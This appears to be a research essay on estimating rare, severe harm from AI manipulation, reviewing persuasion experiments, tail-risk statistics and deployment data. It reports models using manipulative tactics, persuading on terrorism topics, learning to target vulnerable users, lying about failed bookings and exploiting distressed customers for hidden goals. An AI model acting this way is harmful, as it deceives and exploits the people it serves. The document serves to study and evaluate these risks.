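| | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1.2 | Tail index 1.05 | Tail index 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $1,590 | $1,780 | $1,940 | $2,000 |
| Mean | $3,000 | $6,000 | $21,000 | Infinite |
| 99% value at risk | $21,500 | $46,400 | $80,300 | $100,000 |
| 99% tail value at risk | $64,600 | $278,500 | $1.7 million | Infinite |
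| Mean, losses capped at $1 million | $2,940 | $4,740 | $6,840 | $7,910 |
| 99% tail value at risk, losses capped at $1 million | $58,300 | $152,900 | $270,600 | $330,300 |

There is seldom enough data to tell which of these columns applies. The standard error of the Hill estimator is roughly the tail index divided by the square root of the number of large losses used. With 100 large losses and an estimate of 1.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.96 to 1.44, so the tail value at risk could be anything from about $80,000 to infinity.

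Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, found this problem in real data. Of more than 132,000 cyber events, only 3,792 had a recorded loss and the necessary details about the company. Among 668 losses in the information industry, the median was $37,740 and the mean about $12 million. The largest loss, $5 billion, was about 62% of the total for the industry. Without it, the mean would be about $4.6 million. Some of the largest reported losses may never have been paid in full, so the researchers also tried estimators that trim extreme values. The choice of method could make the same kind of cover look affordable or too expensive to sell.

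This example shows that expected loss is also sensitive to the tail. If the true mean is infinite, expected loss and tail loss are infinite too and therefore unusable, while frequency, the median and value at risk remain finite. Where an infinite mean is possible, Chen and Wang recommend methods that use the ranking of losses instead of their average. They also describe the St. Petersburg paradox, the oldest warning against relying on an infinite mean. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play.

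Capping losses makes every measure finite, and a cap is realistic for an individual's money. With a cap of $1 million, lowering the index from 1.5 to 1.2 multiplies tail value at risk by 2.6, instead of 4.3 without a cap. But the result then depends on the cap. At an index of 1, raising the cap from $1 million to $10 million would increase tail value at risk from about $330,000 to $561,000. An insurer can write its cap into a contract, but someone measuring the harm from an AI model has to estimate one, and harms other than lost money may have no obvious maximum.

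## What do tests of AI manipulation measure now?

Researchers who test AI models for manipulation have few records of actual losses like those insurers can use, so they run experiments designed to avoid serious harm. The results show how often a model tries to persuade people, or how often and how far it succeeds. They provide little information about expected loss and almost none about tail loss.

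### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people to find out whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate them. Each experiment took place in the UK, the US or India and concerned public policy, finance or health. Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy, how they would divide $1,000 of imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned about a third of them at random to each of three conditions:

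- With explicit steering, participants talked to the model, which had instructions to push them towards one option and to use specific manipulative tactics.
- With non-explicit steering, the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and its instructions forbade it to invent information or deceive anyone.
- In the control condition, participants talked to no AI and read flip cards with arguments that favoured one option.

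Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial adviser. The other involved money. In the policy experiments, Americans could give up some or all of a $3 bonus to support a non-profit organisation. In the finance experiments, they could stake a $1 bonus on the investments they had chosen. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

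The study reports its main results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. These are the figures for people in the finance experiments who started out neutral or already leaning towards the option the model or cards favoured:

| | View grew much stronger | View did not | Share | Odds |
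|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 316 | 328 | 49.1% | 0.96 |
| Flip cards | 99 | 489 | 16.8% | 0.20 |

The odds ratio is (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489), or 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. The share of people whose view grew stronger was 2.9 times as high with the model as with the cards, not 4.76 times. Odds ratios also don't show how many extra people a model affected. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1% to 2%, which is one more person in every 100, or from 50% to 67%, which is 17 more.

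The main odds ratios, with explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second, were:

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| View grew stronger | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| View flipped to the other side | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

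An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval excludes 1. By these figures, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Without explicit steering, people who discussed supplements with it were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards.

But the order of the three subjects depends heavily on the cards. With explicit steering, 59% of eligible participants strengthened their view in health, 56% in public policy and 49% in finance, the reverse of the order by odds ratio. With the cards alone, the shares were 58% in health, 47% in public policy and only 17% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have worked so well because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. The odds ratio compares the model with one particular set of cards, so the same model would look more manipulative if evaluators wrote weaker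 cards.

Results also differed significantly between India and the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, Indian participants were more likely than the others to make a commitment, even though fewer of them had strengthened their views.

### What do yes-or-no outcomes leave out?

The researchers recorded each view on a scale of 101 points and then reduced the change to a yes or a no. A view counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint in the direction the model wanted. These examples show how the rules work:

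| View before | View after | Change | Counts as a success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95 | 5 points | Yes |
| 50 | 74 | 24 points | No |
| 49 | 51 | 2 points | Yes |
| 5 | 100 | 95 points | Yes |
| 5 | 49 | 44 points | No |

Two models could therefore rank in the wrong order. If everyone starts at 60, a model that moves them all to 79 changes views by 19 points on average but has a success rate of zero. A model that moves one person in ten to 80 and has no effect on the rest has a success rate of 10%, although the average change is only 2 points.

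Medical statisticians have long warned against this practice. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions*, a set of recommendations for combining clinical trials, calls it "nonsense" to class patients just above a cutoff differently from those just below it. A cutoff can be reasonable when it marks a real decision, such as which fund gets most of someone's money, but it is harder to defend when it is set halfway to the end of a scale.

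The money outcomes lost information in the same way. People could donate their bonus in steps of 10%, but the odds ratio counts donations of 30 cents and $3 equally. In the policy experiments, 14.7% of people donated after explicit steering and 12.1% after reading the cards. If every donor had given the full $3, the model would have cost people an average of about 8 cents more than the cards did, and even the difference in the number of donors could be due to chance. The researchers could calculate the true average from the amounts people chose, which would give a small figure for expected loss.

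A figure for the worst losses would be meaningless, because the study's design prevented anyone from giving up more than a few dollars. On the investment, American and British participants could expect to lose at most half of a $1 or £1 bonus. A model that could persuade one person in a thousand to give up their savings could get the same score as a model that could never do so.

### Do more manipulative tactics mean more success?

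Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity. They used another language model to check each of Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without it. The 8.8% figure matters for ordinary products because it suggests that a model with something to promote may use manipulative tactics without being told to.

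Explicit steering made the tactics more than three times as common, but in public policy it had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those in which it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to do so. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did.

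These associations don't prove that frightening people fails. A model may use fear when someone is already resisting, and that resistance would then explain both the tactic and the failure. The researchers also counted tactics only in public policy, where they had checked the automated judge. Explicit steering changed more views in health and strengthened more views in finance, but nobody knows how much more often the model used the tactics in either area.

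The count is uncertain. The automated judge agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with ordinary people only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the experts' agreement with ordinary people was slightly below zero. Two companies using slightly different judges could report quite different rates for the same model.

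The efficacy figures have the opposite problem, because they include honest persuasion. A person may have moved money into the safe fund because the model frightened them or because it explained risk well. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

### Average changes in attitude

Other researchers keep the size of each change and report the average. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their average rating afterwards with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The models shifted opinion by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated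 that a model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who had initially disagreed.

This average shift is closer to an expected loss than to a frequency, and it doesn't show how the changes are spread across participants. A shift of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved by about that much, or that one person in ten moved by 94 points and the rest didn't move. A model that produced the second pattern would be far more worrying if the belief were dangerous. The researchers have every participant's score, so they could publish the share who moved by more than 50 points alongside the average.

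The effect also fades. A month after talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change. Akbulut and colleagues measured views only at the end of the session, so some of the people they counted as successes may have changed their minds again within weeks.

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues also shows how hard it is to separate manipulation from persuasion. Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, which resembles rational persuasion, but 29.7% of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16.0% on average. Telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims, though they would still misinform anyone who believed them.

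A change in attitude may not lead to a change in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the instructions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, providing information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign. The models changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures they gained came mostly from people who already had.

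Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on what people did was 0.05. With only 15 points, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, so attitudes may still be of some use as a guide, but a company can't assume that the model with the largest effect on attitudes would also have the largest effect on what people do. Signing a petition is also much easier than transferring one's savings, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may not extend to actions that demand more of people.

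### Willingness to persuade people of harmful things

Some topics are too dangerous to test on people. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, avoids the problem by counting attempts to persuade, whether or not they work. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. Another language model played the user, a person who disagreed with the statement. A third model judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade, meaning that it appeared intended to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs or actions.

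The researchers count attempts because an argument that fails with one person may succeed with another, especially when a model can easily repeat it to thousands. They repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). On plainly harmful topics, such as terrorism and child abuse, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so almost every time, up from 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

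Such large differences are useful, and the test can find them without putting anyone at risk. But the rate depends partly on the set-up. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one of which urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate was about 25% with a setting that made the model reason for longer before answering. The test also measures whether a model obeys someone who wants to do harm, which is a different risk from a model manipulating its users unprompted. It gives every attempt the same weight, so a weak argument for joining a terrorist group counts as much as a strong one.

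### When the target is another model

Replacing people with models also makes it cheap to measure success. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had ten models try to change the opinion of another model. The report gives both the average shift in opinion and the share of attempts that produced any shift in the intended direction. In a separate test, the models tried to manipulate another model's vote. Here are the results for four of the ten:

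| | Average opinion shift | Opinion success rate | Vote success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 95.5% | 87.5% |

Here the models rank differently by frequency than by magnitude. Of the ten models, Qwen3-Max came fourth by success rate but ninth by average shift, while Seed-OSS-36B came seventh by success rate and third by average shift. The ranking also depends on the task, since Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate for opinions and the highest for votes.

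These results are weak evidence of how people would respond. Success rates above 80% are far higher than those in most human studies, and Liu and colleagues attribute them to language models' tendency to go along with whoever they are talking to. Simulated people also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with models, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% without it.

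### From a paid conversation to ordinary use

Experiments with people usually pay them to discuss a chosen topic, so they measure the effect of a persuasive conversation but not how often such conversations happen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features, recruited 3,160 American voters to use it, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others had an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

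Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason was that the secretly persuasive chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people using it had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics for everyone, but by the end 40% had still not seen a mention. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if the entire effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

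The study also shows that a company recording only yes-or-no outcomes could miss a small effect. On the full attitude scale, the effect of hidden persuasion was just large enough to distinguish from zero in a one-sided test. When the researchers treated one of the three questions as a hypothetical vote, the effect was 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The open conversation shifted the same vote by 21 points.

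Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracy. Their conclusion is persuasive for political topics that few people raise with a chatbot, but weaker for money, health and relationships, where users often start the conversation and want advice. The average effect can also be small when the effect on a few people is large, such as those who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, and the study was not designed to find them.

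### How rare a harm could a trial rule out?

Suppose that a trial did allow severe harm to occur and that none of its n participants suffered any. The true rate might still not be zero. If each person has a probability p of severe harm, the probability that all n escape it is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is reasonably consistent with seeing no cases is the one that makes this probability 5%, which gives:

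95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Drug researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, regulators expect companies to use it when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in their trials, and it also works for subgroups of patients. For Google DeepMind's study and two larger imaginary ones, it gives these limits:

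| People in one condition | Highest rate consistent with no cases |
|---|---|
| About 280 (health in India, explicit steering) | 1 in 93 |
| 1,144 (finance in all countries, explicit steering) | 1 in 380 |
| 3,396 (all explicit steering) | 1 in 1,100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

So even if all 3,396 people who faced explicit steering had been at risk of severe harm and none had suffered it, the study could not have ruled out a rate of one in 1,100. The imaginary model C, which causes one person in 100,000 to lose $150,000, would have had a 97% chance of harming nobody in a group that size. Two models that both scored zero would look equally safe, even if one harmed a hundred times as many people as the other.

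The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, advises readers who see a claim of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. A study the size of Akbulut and colleagues' could at best have set an upper limit of one in 1,100 on the rate of severe harm. Their study doesn't provide even that limit, because they looked only at bonuses and stated views within a single session.

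Small samples make it hard to compare models even on common outcomes. An earlier test with 610 British participants, run for Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), found no statistically significant difference in manipulative efficacy between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds ratio for one kind of belief change had more than doubled, but the error bars were too wide to show whether the increase was real. They think a real increase is the most likely explanation. The data are consistent with that, but they don't rule out that the models were equally manipulative. Google nevertheless relied mainly on this test when it decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its capability threshold for manipulation.

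### Why trials can't cause severe harm

A larger trial would solve the statistical problem but raise an ethical one. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 people. If the model did cause severe harm at that rate, the trial would severely harm three of them on average. Patients in a drug trial may accept such a risk because the drug could help them, but people gain nothing from being manipulated out of their savings.

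Akbulut and colleagues argue for using low stakes in experiments because researchers can't defend causing real harm. They add that manipulation can do many kinds of harm, not all of them severe, and that a test should be able to detect the milder ones. They also say that a small harm to each person can add up to a large harm to society.

Both arguments are sound, but they support measuring frequency and expected loss rather than worst losses. A low-stakes test is much better suited to finding a model that slightly shifts millions of votes than one that ruins a few hundred people. To learn about the second kind of model from such a test, an evaluator would have to assume that a model that is better at winning small bonuses is also better at winning life savings. People might guard their savings more carefully than a dollar from a researcher, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger.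 But someone lonely, ill or in debt might be far easier to manipulate than a paid volunteer who knows the session will soon end.

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the study, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The company is looking for ethical ways to test situations with higher stakes, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Such tests could show whether the effects of manipulation grow or shrink as a decision becomes more important to the person making it, but they would still have to stop well short of causing the worst losses.

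## How can rare, severe manipulation by a model be estimated?

Researchers can't ethically cause severe harm in an experiment, so they have to estimate it from other evidence. They can study how a model responds to simulated vulnerable users, how its risk grows with the number of queries, and what appears in records of real conversations.

### Why can an average hide targeting?

Two models could each lead 1% of their users into a ruinous decision, with the same expected loss, but distribute the risk differently. The first affects users at random. The second affects only the 2% of users who are lonely, ill or in debt, and leads half of them into a ruinous decision. A vulnerable person therefore faces a 1% risk from the first model and a 50% risk from the second.

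A test is also more likely to miss the targeting model. The main results of Akbulut and colleagues are averages over everyone in a condition. In their finance experiments, 2% of the 1,144 people who faced explicit steering would be about 23 people, and the number would be smaller if people in crisis seldom volunteer for studies.

An early experiment showed that training can produce a model that singles out some users for manipulation, without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to earn approving ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one set-up, the chatbot acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice, the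 model learned to recognise the 2% from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

Standard tests did not reveal the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy set-up. In another set-up, the chatbot learned to lie about bookings that had failed. When the researchers filtered out conversations that a second model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking.

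These experiments show that targeting can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure themselves and didn't test real users. The background information often hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the model still learned to target them without that hint.

Later work suggests the incentive exists outside simulations, but may be weaker. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love" reactions from real users of the Meta AI chatbot, combined with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Sharma and colleagues found that users' approval of potentially distorting conversations fell below average when there were signs that they had acted on the advice and regretted it, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores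 replies during training, on 360 artificial conversations. It neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged replies that took over the user's judgement.

Targeting can also come from a company's instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, asked 15 models to choose between two options in everyday situations, such as a $150 travel voucher and a $420 refund. They then secretly told each model to promote the option it had not recommended. Each customer either mentioned a vulnerability or said the opposite, for example that money was tight or that it was not an issue. The researchers measured targeting as:

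targeting = rise in exploitative replies to vulnerable customers − rise in exploitative replies to the others

Twelve of the 15 models used the customer's distress or lack of money to push the hidden goal. Across the nine open models, targeting was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. For the newest Gemini model in the test, the figures were 19.4 and 21.6. But GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers who were short of money less than those who were not, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the hidden goal. Targeting is therefore avoidable, and evaluators are more likely to find it if they report results separately for vulnerable people. Jiang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, so their results don't show how many customers would have complied or what they would have lost.

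### How does extreme-value forecasting work?

Extreme value theory uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how large rarer ones would be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to queries that might make a model misbehave. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, usually 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the queries that the model will receive after release.
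2. For each query, estimate the probability p that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses can still have a probability of one in a million.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

   ln(share of queries with at least this score) = intercept + slope × score

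5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. The fitted line puts the probability of severe manipulation at one in a million (10⁻⁶) for a query at the edge of the riskiest 1%, and at one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for a query at the edge of the riskiest 0.1%. In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would therefore have a probability of roughly 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 roughly 1 in 60. Yet if the evaluator had drawn only one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries, the model would almost certainly have passed.

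Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even large relative errors were small in absolute terms. About a third of forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

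The longest projections covered about three orders of magnitude. Projecting from 1,000 test queries to the billions that popular models receive every day would take at least six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but their experiments can't confirm it.

The forecast also depends on the sample containing the kinds of query that cause the worst behaviour. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. If one user in 10,000 is having a manic episode, a sample of 1,000 users has a 90% chance of including none, while a million users would include about 100. A line fitted to the other users' queries may not predict how the model responds to those 100. Schwarzer and Niekum improved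 the forecasts by training the model until its worst behaviour followed them more closely, but an evaluator assessing a finished model can't do this.

Estimating p for each query is difficult too, because a reply with a probability of one in 10,000 takes thousands of attempts to observe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the work by altering a model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often. They then gave each harmful reply a weight:

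weight = probability of the reply from the original model ÷ probability of the reply from the altered model

The average weight, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates how often the original model would misbehave. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeating each query, but it requires access to the model's internal workings.

Their results also show that counting rare behaviour can change how models rank. With a single reply to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6%. Llama looked safer with more replies, up to about 1,000 per request. But after 10,000 replies to each request, Llama had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the probability of a harmful answer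 from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%.

All of these methods forecast what a model writes, not how much people lose. The person most likely to receive a manipulative reply may have little money, while someone with a large pension may be much less likely to receive one. To estimate tail loss, evaluators would also need to know who acts on the reply, how much they could lose, and whether the people with most to lose are easier or harder to manipulate. They cannot infer the tail index of the losses from the tail index of the scores. Manipulation may also build up over many messages, whereas these forecasts mostly concern a single reply.

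### What do real conversations show?

Companies can search far more conversations than any experiment could produce. The 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied all took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis or unusual emotional attachment. The two companies count different things:

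| Sign | Share of conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | – | – |
| Claude: severe potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | – | – |
| Claude: severe potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 | – | – |
| Claude: evidence that a user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | – | – |
| Claude: evidence that a user took a distorted action | 0.018% | – | – |
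| ChatGPT: possible psychosis or mania | – | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| ChatGPT: possible suicidal thoughts or plans | – | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| ChatGPT: possible emotional reliance | – | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. If 0.07% of them show possible signs of psychosis or mania, that is about 560,000 people a week, the same figure as in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Multiplying this by 52 could overstate the number of people per year, because the same person may show signs in many weeks. The three categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

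The rates for Claude and ChatGPT are not comparable, because Claude's is a share of conversations and ChatGPT's is a share of people. Suppose that everyone had ten conversations with Claude in a week. If each affected person had only one conversation with a severe potential to distort beliefs, 0.76% of users would be affected, but if all ten of their conversations had it, only 0.076% would be. The same number of severe conversations could therefore affect ten times fewer people, but each of them could be harmed much more.

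OpenAI's categories describe warning signs in users, which don't establish that ChatGPT harmed them. A user may have been suicidal long before opening ChatGPT and may have received good advice there. Any service with 800 million weekly users would include many people in crisis, even if it had no effect on anyone. A company could learn something about a model's contribution by giving a new version to a random group of users first, then comparing later signs of crisis in that group with those in users still on the old version. This would measure the difference between the two versions, but not the effect of using a chatbot at all.

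Some of the signs are also false positives. OpenAI compares detecting them to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.07% of users are in crisis and a classifier detects 90% of them, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Only about 39% of the people it flags would be in crisis.

The classifications by Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring manipulation because they describe the exchange, not just the user. But Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for these replies, and that Claude went along with users rather than steering them. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition, since flattery can weaken someone's reasoning even when they asked for it.

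Even the evidence that users acted can't be used to estimate the size of the worst losses, because the study gives no amounts. The consequences users described included financial losses, legal trouble and damaged relationships. Sharma and colleagues think their rates for such cases are probably underestimates, because many people who regret an action never return to tell the chatbot. Classification errors could also make the rates too high or too low. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a severe case rated as moderate as agreement.

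Automated judges may be worse at recognising subtle manipulation. Jiang and colleagues asked general-purpose models to separate exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones. Guessing would be right half the time, and the best of these models averaged 62% accuracy. Smaller models trained for the task reached 79%, or 83% when they could also read the customer's message, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training. If a company finds no manipulation in a million conversations, its detector may have missed it.

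Real conversations can also help to test a model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how researchers take conversations with an earlier model, remove a reply and have the new model write a replacement. After release, OpenAI can compare the rate of unwanted replies in the simulation with the rate in real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92% of the time. That is useful for comparing versions, but the direction of a change is easier to predict than the rate of a very rare event. By the rule of three, finding no cases in a million simulated replies would put an upper limit of about 1 in 330,000 on the rate, provided that the judge missed nothing.

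Another weakness, specific to manipulation, is that the simulation can't show a new model gradually gaining someone's trust, because the user's earlier messages were responses to the old model. Outside researchers also don't have the company's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether public collections could be used instead.

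### Can other evidence fill the gap?

An evaluator could deliberately recruit more vulnerable people, then correct for their real share of users:

overall rate = vulnerable share × rate among vulnerable people + remaining share × rate among everyone else

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a test of some mild harm affects 30 of 1,000 vulnerable participants and none of 1,000 others. The vulnerable group contributes 2% × 3%, or 0.06%, to the overall rate. But finding no cases among the 1,000 others is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3% in that group, which could add 0.29 percentage points to the overall rate. Oversampling vulnerable people therefore measures their risk well but leaves the overall rate uncertain by a factor of about six.

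Without the correction, oversampling makes a model look too dangerous. In OpenAI's automated tests, an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 92% of difficult mental health conversations. The company chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Oversampling can also make a model look too safe if the evaluator chooses the wrong group. Jiang and colleagues found that the open models exploited customers more when they said they knew a lot about the subject than when they said they knew little. The people in the worst condition are also the hardest to include, because ethical limits on experiments are stricter for them.

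Evaluators can simulate victims losing their life savings without hurting anyone, and can create thousands of victims with any weakness. The main bias of these simulations is probably to overestimate manipulation, because the language models playing the victims tend to be agreeable. Simulated victims can also be unrealistic in ways that are hard to predict. Williams and colleagues had to replace their first simulator in one set-up because it did not behave enough like a person. Errors also compound over long conversations. If a simulator makes each step towards a harmful outcome 10% too likely over 20 turns, the estimated probability of that outcome will be nearly seven times too high.

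The size of a simulated loss is even less informative, because whoever writes the scenario decides how much the victim owns. Simulations can help find dangerous tactics and compare models, but their estimates of the worst losses are mostly assumptions. Evaluators could check whether simulated victims respond like real people by having them repeat experiments that people have already completed, but only for low-stakes situations.

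Case files from scams that used AI record real victims and losses. A full file may also contain the messages and the date of each payment, which would show how the losses grew. But police and banks are more likely to investigate large losses, so the average loss in the files is higher than the true average. For example, if 90% of victims lose $1,000 and 10% lose $50,000, the true average is $5,900. If the victims with large losses are ten times as likely to have a case file, the average in the files will be about $27,000.

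Case files also leave out everyone who received the same messages and lost nothing, so they can't be used to estimate how often such messages cause losses. Like complaints, they overrepresent scams in which the use of AI was obvious, and they rarely identify the model. They are of little use for estimating losses when a chatbot manipulates people without a criminal's involvement.

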